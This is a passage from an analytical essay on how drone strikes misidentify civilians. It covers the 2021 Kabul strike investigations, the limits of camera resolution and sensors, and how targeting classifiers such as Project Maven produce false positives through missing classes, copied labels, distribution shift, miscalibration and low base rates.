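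McKenzie said that his forces tracked many other people that day but lacked the resources to follow anyone else as closely. The analysts therefore had eight hours of detail about one white Corolla and nothing similar about an ordinary one. Following a second driver making deliveries might have helped, because they would probably have seen him carry bags and make odd stops too.

Said blamed confirmation bias for much of this. In The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike*, political scientist Micah Zenko said that everyone was primed to look for another car bomb, and that people who are primed and short of time take mental shortcuts.

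### The wrong house, and so the wrong car

The calculation above started from odds of 1 to 10, which assumed that ISIS-K was using the compound. If it was not, the stop at 8:52 was almost no evidence of a threat.

McKenzie said in September that the intelligence had been "wrong on this vehicle". In November, however, Said saw no reason to question the intelligence itself. He thought the failure was probably in the "correlation of that intelligence to a specific house", and then to a specific car, and said there was "an art" to making those links. Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* gives the fullest version of his remarks.

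Choosing the wrong car is a different error from misreading a bag or a jug. Analysts may receive a report that planners are meeting in a certain area and will use a white Corolla. Somebody then has to decide which house and which Corolla the report is about. A related task, matching sensor readings to objects, is called data association and is often performed by software. The analysts chose the wrong car, Ahmadi's, but appear to have followed it correctly from then on. When a reporter asked McKenzie whether they had confused it with another vehicle along the way, he answered that they had selected this one at the compound and stayed with it all day.

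Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Kabul had 20,000 harmless white Corollas and one with a bomb. The odds that any one of them had the bomb would be 1 to 20,000. A stop at a real ISIS-K safe house might multiply those odds by 2,000, to 1 to 10. A stop at the house of an aid worker's boss would not change them, and the five acts described above would raise them only to about 1 to 8,000. Watching the car for more hours could not show the analysts which kind of house it had visited, because what they saw it do afterwards was evidence about the car, not the house. They needed to know who lived there, and McKenzie said that no US forces or proxies were on the ground to help.

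It is still not entirely clear how wrong the military was about the compound. McKenzie insisted that it was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K because, he said, militants launched rockets at the airport from there less than a day later, but later in the same briefing he said they had fired from "near" it. New York Times reporting cited by Just Security suggests that the military still did not know where the real ISIS building was. Rockets fired from a nearby street would be consistent with the military having a correct report about the neighbourhood but misidentifying the house.

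Outsiders also cannot check Said's defence of the intelligence, because the reports are secret. He told reporters that the military never tracked the Corolla it should have been following, and according to Stars and Stripes (2021) nobody ever found that car. Zenko said that such incidents are almost always "an intelligence assessment problem". Zenko and Said may disagree less than it seems, because deciding which house a report refers to is part of assessing intelligence.

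### Two minutes in the courtyard

McKenzie's description of this as "not a rushed strike" is fair as far as the car is concerned. But by his own timeline, the car arrived in the courtyard only two minutes before the impact, so the strike cell had two minutes to work out who else was there. It reported two adult men, one inside the car and one beside it.

Said's investigators found a child in footage from about two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child's presence was "100% not obvious" and that a viewer would have to be looking for it. According to Just Security, he later told The New York Times that footage from nine seconds before the launch showed two children and four adults, though he thought the children were easy to miss then too.

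Some of the people in the courtyard were hard for the drones to see. According to Central Command's investigation, as quoted by Airwars, "trees and courtyard overhang" limited the drones' viewing angles. One witness said that the civilians had been "masked" in the courtyard. When McKenzie's staff reviewed the footage, they found only a few partly hidden forms moving about. The obstructed view does not rule out a mistake by the analysts, who could have overlooked a child who was visible for a moment while others were out of sight.

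McKenzie said the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians, although its poor view was a reason for doubt. If trees and a roof hide children seven times out of ten, seeing none lowers the odds that children are there by only 30%. The courtyard belonged to a family home, and it was late afternoon. The Intercept reports that the children were running to the car to greet Ahmadi.

According to CNN and New York Times reports cited by Just Security, CIA analysts had indications that children were present, but the analysts were elsewhere and the information did not reach the operators in time. Said appeared to confirm this, though he was vague because of classification. He said the support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat. In the Mosul strike on the blue Opel, the people visible in the footage were not mentioned in the chat either.

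### Which investigation found what

The military produced three reviews, and the public has seen very little of any of them. McKenzie ordered the first, an AR 15-6, within 24 hours of the strike. This is the most detailed kind of inquiry that the US military makes into civilian harm, and it was the basis for his admission on 17 September. The New York Times requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and published 66 partly redacted pages in early 2023. The remarks about trees and careful loading come from these pages. They also show that six of nine witnesses heard about possible civilian deaths almost immediately, one of them about 20 minutes after the strike. Analysts concluded within three hours that three children had died, three days before Milley's "righteous strike" remark.

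Austin ordered the second review, which Said led. Said's team questioned 29 people under oath, including 22 directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier work. The full report is classified, but Said's press briefing and a fact sheet, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), are public. The pages released in 2023 belong to the earlier inquiry, so they do not contain the evidence behind his conclusions.

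The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General carried out the third review. Its *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022) is also classified, and the public page gives little more than the title and date.

In the published accounts, people interpreted what Ahmadi did that day. Vergun, in *Air Force Official Briefs Media on Deadly Drone Strike in Kabul*, says drone operators and intelligence analysts did the monitoring, and McKenzie spoke of the strike team's interpretation of what the car and its occupants did. Neither mentions an automated tool that picked out the car or recognised its cargo. Software may still have been involved, since McKenzie said that most of the threat reports came from signals intelligence, and computers could plausibly have sorted some of it. The classified reports may say more, but there is no public evidence that an algorithm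 caused the mistake.

### An honest mistake

Said called the strike "an honest mistake". In his fact sheet, he attributed the deaths to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and found no violation of law, including the law of war. He also found no criminal negligence. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* quotes him describing an "aggregate process breakdown" that involved many people. He recommended changes to procedure and left any discipline to the chain of command.

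The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Ahmadi's family and NEI, rejected much of this. In a joint response published by the ACLU, NEI's president, Steven Kwon, called the investigation "deeply disappointing and inadequate". He could not understand how the military had followed an aid worker for eight hours without finding out who he was or why he was at an American aid organisation's office. Hina Shamsi, an ACLU lawyer, said that such errors were all too common in American strikes and that the recommendations would not prevent another one. She also objected that officials had left their allegations about Ahmadi uncorrected for 19 days. CIVIC also denied that the mistakes were unique and asked the military to publish Said's report, as it had done with earlier investigations.

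The dispute is about how far the operators' good faith excuses them, since nobody claims that the strike cell knew it was attacking a family. Said considered whether their conclusions were reasonable given the information they had, and he reported that nobody he asked about a decision gave him "an illogical answer". This is a weak test of the overall judgement, because each person can have a sensible reason for his own step, such as noticing a bag because a bomber had used one, while the group still ends up far too confident. The test also takes the available information as given, whereas Kwon's complaint is largely about information the operators did not have. After twenty years in Kabul, the military could reasonably have been expected to know where an American aid organisation worked.

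Said partly answered this when he told reporters that the car shared other, classified features with the ISIS Corolla. If those features were distinctive, the operators had better grounds for their confidence than the public evidence suggests. That evidence consists of a very common car, a house that was probably the wrong one, and what Ahmadi did during a day's work.

Said also argued that the strike was too unusual to support conclusions about the drone programme. The circumstances were exceptional. The airport bombing had happened three days earlier, American troops could not leave the airport, and analysts normally spend days or longer studying a suspect's pattern of life. But the critics are more convincing, because operators at the cotton gin in 2016 had also mistaken ordinary goods for explosives and taken a misleading blast as confirmation, without a comparable emergency.

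In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would hold nobody accountable for the deaths, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kabul airstrike*.

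## What can the sensors not show?

In the Kabul courtyard, trees and an overhang hid people from the drones, so even an open-minded analyst could not have counted them. Limits like this affect what the images contain, before anyone interprets them. The most basic is how much detail a camera can record from several kilometres away.

### How much ground a pixel covers

The width of ground that one pixel of a digital image covers is called the ground sample distance:

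$$\text{ground sample distance} = \frac{R \times p}{f}$$

Each pixel covers a width of *R* × *p* ÷ *f* at the target, where *R* is the distance to the target, *p* is the pixel pitch (the spacing of the pixels on the sensor chip) and *f* is the focal length of the lens. For a hypothetical drone camera 6,000 m from its target, with 15-micrometre pixels and a focal length of 1 m, that width is 6,000 × 0.000015 ÷ 1 = 0.09 m, or 9 cm. A person 50 cm across fills between five and six pixels, and a face fills fewer than two. A rifle barrel and a spade handle are both narrower than one pixel. If the camera views the ground at a slant, each pixel covers a longer stretch of it.

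The Johnson criteria, which the US Army researcher John Johnson presented in 1958, are the usual test of whether a sensor shows enough detail to detect, recognize or identify a target. *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria* (Donohue, 1991) describes his method. Trained observers looked through a night-vision device at a military target they could barely detect. Johnson then showed them a pattern of dark and light bars with the same contrast, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely tell them apart. He counted how many line pairs (one dark bar and one light) of that width fitted across the target's smallest dimension. He did the same for recognition and identification.

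The relevant dimension of a person is width, according to *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001). A line pair needs at least two pixels. The table combines Johnson's results for a standing soldier with the invented camera. Johnson gave no definitions, so the ones here are later ones that Donohue quotes.

| Level | What the observer can tell | Line pairs | Pixels | Greatest distance | Width of view (1,280 pixels) |
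|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something is there | 1.5 | 3 | 11,100 m | 213 m |
| Recognition | Its class, such as a man or a truck | 3.8 | 7.6 | 4,390 m | 84 m |
| Identification | The type, such as a policeman or a pickup | 8.0 | 16 | 2,080 m | 40 m |

At 6,000 m the person spans 2.8 line pairs, which is enough for detection but just short of the average of 3 needed for recognition. Johnson and a colleague lowered that requirement from 4 in 1974. Movement helps with recognition, because a small blob that walks is probably a person. A child 30 cm across spans only 1.7 line pairs, and at that level of detail it is easy to mistake a child for an object, as analysts did in Ramadi.

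"Identification" in this table means distinctions such as telling one model of tank from another, the example Ratches and colleagues give. This is different from positive identification, although a tank's model usually shows whose it is. *Infrared detection, recognition and identification of handheld objects* (2012) notes that the only standard target for comparing the range of military thermal cameras was based on a battle tank seen from the front. It also says there is "no direct way" to separate friend from foe in asymmetric conflicts, where one side is typically an irregular force.

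Researchers have therefore also tested whether observers can tell what people are holding. In *Handheld threat object identification performance of 2D visible imagery versus 3D*, Krapels, Driggers and colleagues (2005) showed observers twelve objects at eight resolutions. Some were weapons, such as a hand grenade, and others were objects that look similar, such as a mobile phone. Either the grenade or the phone would fill a pixel or two in the hypothetical camera's image.

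### How far to trust the Johnson criteria

Johnson's figures are averages for the point at which observers succeed about half the time. Donohue criticises him for leaving out the raw data and saying little about the observers or the background. In later experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, which Donohue summarises, observers needed 0.5 line pairs to detect a target half the time in a plain scene, but 2.5 in a heavily cluttered one. To succeed 80% of the time in heavy clutter, they needed 5. If those figures carry over to people, an observer using the invented camera over a crowded market would miss a given person nearly half the time.

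Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, call Johnson's criteria "fundamentally flawed". The criteria depend only on the finest pattern an observer can make out, so two cameras with the same limit get the same score even if one shows coarser shapes with much clearer contrast. Their replacement metric includes coarser detail, and they report that it predicts performance better.

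The criteria are still a reasonable rough guide. Ratches and colleagues, who worked at the army laboratory that developed the model, report that it predicted the range at which soldiers could perform these tasks to within about 20%. But they add that observers in the field trials were told to answer only when very confident, which kept false alarms extremely rare. The resulting curves show how often people correctly name a target, so they give little idea of how often an analyst who has to report something will mistake a spade for a rifle.

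### Detail or width

A row of 1,280 pixels, each covering 9 cm, spans about 115 m, and the camera cannot see anyone outside that strip. If an operator zooms in until a person fills 16 pixels, the strip narrows to only 40 m. Zooming out widens the view but shortens the distance at which the sensor can detect things, as Lombardo notes in *Target Acquisition Paper*.

If the target is in the middle of the 115 m strip, the nearest side edge is about 58 m away. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers that distance in roughly four seconds, and someone running at 4 m/s covers it in about 14. If a weapon takes 20 seconds to arrive, either could reach the target after the operator has seen an empty street and fired.

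Khan found that in more than half of the cases that the coalition fighting ISIS deemed credible, somebody entered the target frame between the weapon's release and its impact. Most of these strikes killed one or two people, and together the strikes accounted for 10% of the civilian casualties that the military acknowledged. In March 2017, shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart near an ISIS mortar tube in Mosul. The operators had already called off two weapon releases that day because civilians had come into view.

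Some of these people may have stepped out of a doorway inside the picture rather than entered from beyond its edge. The share is also probably inflated because, as Hathaway and Khan point out, these are the deaths the military is most likely to notice on its own.

A second aircraft can watch the wider scene while the first keeps a close view of the target. In February 2017, the coalition had two aircraft over a funeral in Mosul where it was attacking a "high value individual", but the crews used both to zoom in on him. Two civilians were hit. Khan writes that they were injured, while Hathaway and Khan write that they died. The reviewers thought nobody could have predicted the civilians' presence with reasonable certainty, but they recommended using another aircraft for a wider view.

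### Heat, roofs and smoke

A thermal camera shows differences in heat, not colour. Red paint and the white paint around it are often at much the same temperature, so a red cross or crescent on a hospital roof may not show up in the image. Devitt, Scholz and colleagues (2021) warn in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* that a pilot using infrared cannot count on seeing such markings, and that dust, cloud and darkness can also hide them. On a summer afternoon the ground may be about as warm as a person's clothes, and the low contrast makes the person hard to see, however many pixels they fill.

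Daylight and thermal cameras cannot see through roofs. In June 2016 the coalition attacked an ISIS fighter on a motorcycle near Mosul University, during Ramadan, when the shops were full. The strike killed five civilians: one in a courtyard full of trees, one at a fruit stall under a blue tarpaulin, one under the awning of an ice-cream shop, and a father and daughter sitting in a car. The military acknowledged only two injured civilians, both visible in the footage before the strike.

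The angle of view can hide people too. In January 2017 the coalition hit a building in East Mosul where three families were sheltering. The weapon malfunctioned and the building only partly collapsed. The strike team reported no civilians, and the coalition hit the building again. Reviewers later saw on the video that four adults and four children had been moving in the rubble before the second strike. According to the assessment, the drone's angle obscured the view of these eight people, yet the video "clearly shows" them. The reviewers may have had footage from another angle, or the team may have missed people who were visible.

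Smoke mostly affects the decision to strike again and the search for victims. After a strike on a supposed weapons factory in Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, officers had two minutes of video in which "no human activity was observed", but they also noted that heat and smoke obscured the area. The coalition rejected the claim of civilian deaths there for lack of evidence.

### What the video link loses

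An analyst in another country sees a compressed version of the video that the camera took. Uncompressed colour video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 30 frames a second needs about 660 megabits per second. If a satellite link carries 5 megabits per second (an invented but modest figure), software has to shrink the video more than a hundredfold. It typically sends a complete frame now and then, and only approximate changes in between. Faint, small details, such as a person five pixels wide, are among the first to be lost. It is unclear how much of the graininess in the coalition's footage came from compression.

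The link also adds delay. If the picture reaches the analyst two seconds late, a car travelling at 50 km/h has already moved another 28 m, and an order to abort takes time to travel back.

### A phone and the person carrying it

Intercepted signals can fill some of these gaps, because a phone can transmit through a roof that blocks a camera. But a receiver locates only a handset or SIM card, within some margin of error, and people lend phones, sell them and leave them at home with their families.

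Suppose a commander has his phone with him 80% of the time, and analysts pick the right house from its signal 60% of the time. If the two are independent, he has the phone and they pick the right house only 48% of the time. In the other cases, somebody else has the phone, or the analysts have picked a neighbour's house, or both. Hearing him speak on the phone just before the strike would largely confirm that he has it, but not that the house is the right one. The drone video could not identify him either, because a face in it is less than two pixels wide.

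Devitt, Scholz and colleagues describe an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm, which found that misidentification often came from attaching intelligence to the wrong person or place. Hathaway and Khan found at least four coalition strikes on "high-value individuals" in which the target was absent or survived but civilians were killed or hurt. In April 2016 the coalition attacked a house in East Mosul to kill Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for ISIS, and killed four civilians. American officials told Australia he was dead, but he was arrested months later crossing into Turkey. It is not known whether phone data contributed to any of the four strikes.

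### Civilians nobody detected

Failure to detect civilians was a factor in a fifth of the cases in the military's files and slightly less than a fifth of the casualties. At the sites The New York Times visited, it was a factor in 37% of the credible cases and nearly three-quarters of all civilian deaths and injuries.

The gap exists partly because the military's reviewers relied on video, and people hidden by a roof before a strike were often hidden by rubble afterwards. A few very deadly strikes, such as the one at Tokhar, also strongly affect the newspaper's figure for the share of casualties.

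These figures reflect analysts' mistakes as well as the limits of the sensors. Khan writes that in many cases civilians were visible in the footage, but analysts either missed them or did not mention them in the chat. Other analysts saw them and drew the wrong conclusion. Before a strike on a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul in March 2016, surveillance showed ten children playing nearby. The military classed them as "transient", meaning only passing through, and expected a night attack to reduce the danger. One participant in the target review objected that children in that area would be playing close to home. The coalition later accepted that ten children had died, while the newspaper counted 21 dead from one family.

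### Why "no civilians seen" proves little

Analysts sometimes judged an area clear after a "collateral scan", a quick look around the target, that lasted as little as 11 seconds. Strikes on two supposed ISIS headquarters in densely populated districts of Tabqa killed at least ten civilians. Officers had one minute of footage of the first and less than two minutes of the second. A reviewer said the footage of the second was of "insufficient duration, resolution, and proximity".

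How much a scan proves depends on how often an occupied house looks empty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a house has a 50% chance of having a family inside, and that if it does, someone steps outside for two minutes about once an hour, at random. An 11-second scan would then miss the family about 96% of the time. A scan of an empty house would always show nobody, so the likelihood ratio is 0.96, and the probability that a family is inside falls only from 50% to 49%. After an hour of watching without seeing anyone, it falls to 26%, and after six hours to about 0.2%.

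The longer watch is this informative only if people come outside and the analyst notices them. Donohue summarises experiments from the 1960s in which Herschel Self found that observers often took minutes to find objects in unlikely places, even when the objects were large and clear enough to recognise quickly. Some observers forgot which parts of a picture they had searched.

Families in Mosul and Raqqa also had good reasons to stay indoors. They slept through the day during Ramadan, sheltered from the heat, and gathered in one house when the fighting came close. The coalition and its partners had advised people in Mosul to shelter at home. If a family never goes outside, an occupied house looks the same on video as an empty one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so six hours of video showing nobody is no stronger evidence that the house is empty than 11 seconds.

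In March 2017 the coalition attacked two ISIS snipers on a roof in the al-Jadida district of Mosul. The weapon set off explosives in the building, which collapsed on at least 101 civilians sheltering on the lower floors. Investigators concluded that the officer who approved the strike could not have predicted that the civilians were there. He could not have seen them, but people in the city had been told to stay inside, so an empty street was weak evidence that the building was unoccupied.

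### What newer sensors change

More pixels reduce the trade-off between detail and width. A camera with ten times as many pixels in each direction would cover a strip 1,150 m wide at 9 cm per pixel, but a person or program would then have to search a hundred times the area. Flying closer also helps, since a small drone whose camera has a focal length of only 5 cm gets the same 9 cm per pixel from 300 m. Cameras that combine daylight colour with infrared can show painted markings by day, and more aircraft can watch for longer.

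Infrared detail is harder to improve from a distance, because light spreads as it passes through a lens. The smallest angle a lens can separate is about 1.22 times the wavelength divided by the lens's diameter. At an infrared wavelength of 4 micrometres, resolving 9 cm from 6,000 m requires a lens about 33 cm across. Identifying a person requires resolving about 3 cm, which takes a lens nearly a metre across, and finer pixels cannot make up for a smaller lens.

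A sharper camera still cannot show a family under a concrete roof, whose phone is in the house, or whether somebody indoors is about to walk into the street.

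## Why does an automated classifier put civilians in the wrong class?

Sharper cameras give analysts more to search, and drones were already filming more than people could watch. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), the reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to give part of this search to software. Maven relies on classifiers, programs that assign what a sensor shows to one of a fixed list of classes and give each assignment a score. A classifier does not get tired, but it can still produce false positives, which here means civilians or civilian objects classed as military targets.

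### From pixels to an alert

To a computer, a black-and-white image is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The usual image classifier, a convolutional neural network, takes a small patch of the grid, perhaps three pixels by three, multiplies each number by a weight and adds them up. With suitable weights, the sum is large where a bright area meets a dark one and close to zero where the brightness is even. Repeating this across the whole image gives a map of edges. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's map, combining edges into corners, and corners into wheels and gun barrels. A network can have tens or hundreds of these layers, according to Scale AI's *Guide to Computer Vision Applications*. The last layer gives a raw number for each class.

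Developers train the network on images that people have labelled, and an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in whichever direction reduces the error. *Project Maven*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, puts Maven's training set at four million or more labelled images of military objects such as warships.

A formula called softmax then converts the raw numbers into scores that add up to 100%:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

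Here *z* is the raw number for a class, *s* is its score and *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a classifier has three classes (rocket launcher, tank and lorry) and gives them the raw numbers 3, 1 and 0 for an image. Their scores are then 84%, 11% and 4%.

The software reports the object only if its confidence score reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it draws a box on the screen and marks the object "rocket launcher", but with a threshold of 90% it shows nothing. Lowering the threshold finds more real launchers but also flags more civilian lorries. A person has to decide which error is more acceptable, missing a launcher or flagging a lorry, because the network has no way to determine this.

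### When the right answer is not on the list

Now suppose the image showed a farm trailer loaded with irrigation pipes. The list has no class for farm trailers, but softmax still divides the 100% among launcher, tank and lorry.

The score also doesn't show how poor the match was. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw numbers, so −7, −9 and −10 give the same scores as 3, 1 and 0. The low numbers may mean that the picture hardly resembles any of the classes, but the operator sees "rocket launcher, 84%" in both cases.

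Some detectors score each class separately, so every score can be low, and others have a class for "background" or "other". An "other" class works well for trailers like those in the training images, but it has to cover nearly everything in the world, and the network learns it only from the examples that somebody thought to collect. In *AI Failures*, Banerjee and Chanda (2020) use the term "omission error" for cases where designers leave out a situation that the system later encounters. They cite a news report that the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian "did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk". In another case, a traffic camera in eastern China reported a driver for holding a phone when he was scratching his face. They treat this as a faulty interpretation, but a missing class would explain it equally well.

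Newer vision-language models can compare an image with phrases that a user types. An analyst can add "a trailer carrying pipes" without retraining the model, but has to think of it first. The analyst can also type "a militant on a motorcycle", and the model will give the phrase a score whether or not an image can show that the rider is a militant.

### Labels copied from analysts

Training teaches a classifier to reproduce the labels it is given, including the wrong ones. Suppose analysts label drone video of men in walled yards, and one in five of the men they label "fighter" is a civilian. A network that reproduces their labels perfectly will also classify those civilians as fighters. It will still score 100% on test images labelled by the same analysts, because the test measures agreement with them.

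Consistent labeling errors do more damage than random ones. A network trained on many examples tends to average out random mistakes. But if analysts always interpret a man opening a gate as "access control" at a headquarters, as the analysts in Mosul did, the training data contain no counterexamples.

The cotton gin north of Raqqa shows how such a label could arise. Officials described the compound as an explosives factory until the reviewers reported. Anyone who added images of it to a training set before then, using that description as the label, would have taught a network that white bags in a yard indicate explosives. There is no public evidence that anyone did, but such a label would stay wrong after the reviewers' report unless somebody changed it.

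### Status is not in the picture

Wood and colleagues list weapons, soldiers and tanks among the things that visual models can recognise. A soldier can be recognised in an image only by a uniform or something equally distinctive. Where fighters dress like everyone else, the pixels do not contain the information needed to classify someone as a "fighter".

Better training cannot help a classifier separate fighters from civilians who look the same in its images. Suppose that three in ten men who look a certain way from above are fighters. Identical images get identical scores, so the most accurate score the classifier can give all of these men is 30%. A threshold below 30% flags all of them, including the seven in ten who are civilians, and a threshold above 30% flags none.

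Maven played no part in the Kabul strike of August 2021, which killed ten people. A member of the Maven team wrote afterwards that the victims would still be alive if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on Maven.

The claim is unconvincing for the car. An object classifier would have reported a white car, several men and some containers, all of which the analysts identified correctly. It could not have shown that the containers held water or that the driver was an aid worker. The claim is more plausible for the children, since the footage showed a child before the launch and software can look for people in every frame. During an early raid in Somalia, a Maven algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. In Kabul, though, the trees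 and the overhang would have obscured the footage for software too.

How the software marks a person can also matter. Manson says in Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team debated whether to mark objects with a box or a blob. A blob could cover whatever a man had on his shoulder, whether a weapon or something harmless.

### Snow, harvests and hidden tanks

A classifier usually works best on images like those it learned from. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift, and it was large when Maven was used in Ukraine in early 2022. According to Bateman and Manson, the software "wasn't adapted to Ukraine or to snow or to tanks". American staff gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv, and the software then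 began to detect objects.

Retraining can work fast when there are plenty of clear new examples. But a tank under a net in a wood looks quite different from a column of tanks on a road. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets on his front because they are all camouflaged.

Weather can be enough to cause a shift. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers using Maven noticed the algorithm getting worse as conditions changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. That improvement depended on somebody noticing the problem. A unit looking for tanks has a good chance of realising that the software has missed one, but it will not find out that the software has marked a tractor as a tank unless somebody checks the tractor.

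Distribution shift can cause false positives as well as missed tanks. If a network was trained on winter images with no combine harvesters in them, it may mistake a harvester's long unloading pipe for a tank's gun in July, when the fields may be full of harvesters. Clothing can also cause false positives. If most of the men in long coats in the training images were fighters, the network may have learned to associate the coats with fighters, and it will then flag shepherds in a district where everybody wears one.

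### A person six pixels wide

In the earlier example of a camera 6,000 m from its target, a person was between five and six pixels across. Many networks shrink an image in stages as they process it. After five halvings, each cell of the final map covers 32 by 32 pixels of the original image, so the person takes up less than a fifth of the cell's width and the rest is ground. Developers can keep finer maps for small objects or enlarge the image first, but enlarging it adds no detail.

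When an image shows so little of a person, the surroundings can determine how the classifier labels them. If the training images showed rifles mostly near trenches and sticks mostly near goats, the classifier is likely to label a man with a stick beside a trench as armed. The analysts in Ramadi who mistook a child for a "heavy object" may have erred in much the same way.

Video adds another problem because each second contains many separate images. Manson told Hendrix that the first Maven algorithms in Somalia assessed each frame separately, so the detection marks flickered on and off. The software was also "picking up everything", and the analysts soon stopped using it.

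A small error rate per frame can make a false flag likely over many frames. Suppose the software wrongly flags a given civilian car in one frame out of 10,000. A minute of video at 30 frames a second has 1,800 frames, so if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.9999¹⁸⁰⁰, or about 16%. With 20 such cars in view, the chance that at least one is flagged is about 97%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the errors are not independent and the true figures would be lower. Developers can also require a detection to persist over several frames before the software displays it. That removes brief errors, but not an error that stays the same in every frame.

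### What Maven's percentages measure

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from a February 2024 Bloomberg feature, whose opening appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to the Kyiv Independent's summary, *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven could do so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Another summary, *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, adds that the figures come from tests and that the analysts were working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

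Military Times reports the figures more broadly, giving 60% for "objects" in general and a fall to below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The narrower version, about tanks and snow, is probably closer to the original.

Read that way, 60% is the share of real tanks that Maven identified. It is not the share of Maven's alerts that were right, which is what matters to a civilian driving a tractor. If the software finds 60 of 100 tanks and also flags 20 tractors, 75% of its alerts are right. If it flags 600 tractors, it still finds 60% of the tanks, but only about 9% of its alerts are right.

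The same distinction may explain two earlier figures that seem to conflict. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. Kraus writes that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Both figures would fit software that marks 80 out of 100 real people and vehicles but also marks 100 rocks and shadows, since 100 of its 180 detections would be wrong. The figures may also come from different weeks or versions of the software.

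Neither Kraus's July 2026 review nor Manson's interviews that spring give a newer percentage. Companies have retrained the algorithms since 2024, so 60% is probably too low for Maven today, at least for tanks in clear weather. But Manson told Bateman that automatic target recognition had not been successful when the software was moved onto drones, although Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer in demonstrations.

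### Ninety per cent sure and mostly wrong

A confidence score is useful to an officer only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the detections it scores at 90% are correct. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the U.S. Air Force described an experimental targeting program that was poorly calibrated, calling it "confidently wrong." According to Military Times, which quotes his remarks to Defense One, the program was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence.

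Simpson blamed training on the wrong data. The usual training method can also make overconfidence worse. The penalty during training is typically the negative logarithm of the score the network gave to the labelled class. A score of 90% gives a penalty of 0.105 and a score of 99% gives 0.010, so the algorithm can keep reducing the penalty by making the scores more extreme, long after every training image is in the right class. The network then gives extreme scores to new images too, including those it gets wrong.

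One remedy is to divide all the raw numbers by a constant before applying softmax. Halving the 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example lowers the top score from 84% to 63%. Developers choose the constant by testing the network on a fresh set of labelled images. The correction is reliable only while the images in use resemble that set, so it offers little protection against distribution shift.

### Behaviour, and a hundred thousand motorcyclists

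Some classifiers use records of behaviour instead of pictures. Their input is a list of measurements, such as how fast someone drives, where they stop, when they travel and with whom. A common type, the random forest, is made up of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements. An algorithm picks each tree's questions using a random part of the training data. A person's score is the share of trees that classify them as a fighter. Israel's Lavender system, which reportedly rated people in Gaza for links to armed groups, is a more recent example of classification by behaviour.

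This automates what the analysts near Raqqa did when they treated riding "in formation" as a signature of an attack. Software has an advantage because it can also count how many civilians ride in groups. Whether that is enough to avoid misclassifying them depends largely on the base rate, the share of real targets among everyone observed.

In a hypothetical region, 200 of the 100,000 motorcyclists are fighters. A classifier finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags 1% of the other motorcyclists.

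| | Fighters | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 998 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 98,802 |
| Total | 200 | 99,800 |

Of the 1,178 people the classifier flags, 180 are fighters, so about 15% of the alerts are right. An alert multiplies the odds that a person is a fighter by 90 (the likelihood ratio), but those odds started at 1 to 499. For 90% of the alerts to be right, the classifier could flag only 20 civilians along with the 180 fighters, so its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.02%.

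An accuracy figure does not show any of this. The classifier puts 98,982 of the 100,000 people in the right class, so it is about 99% accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be more accurate, at 99.8%.

A test can be just as misleading if it contains too many fighters. With 1,000 fighters and 1,000 civilians in the test set, the same classifier flags 900 fighters and 10 civilians, so 99% of its alerts are right. Its scores are also misleading when fighters are much rarer than in the test. A score of 90%, perfectly calibrated on a half-and-half test set, corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one person in 500 is a fighter, the prior odds are 1 to 499, and a person with that score has a less than 2% probability of being a fighter.

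Where fighters are common, far more of the same software's alerts are right. If 20,000 of the 100,000 motorcyclists were fighters, it would flag 18,000 of them and 800 civilians, and 96% of the alerts would be right. The American military applies similar reasoning to a possible war with China. Manson told Bateman that, once commercial ships had been given time to leave, planners might treat everything in an area of sea as hostile and accept software that could detect only that something was there. The argument holds if the civilians have left, but many civilians in Mosul had not.

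### SKYNET

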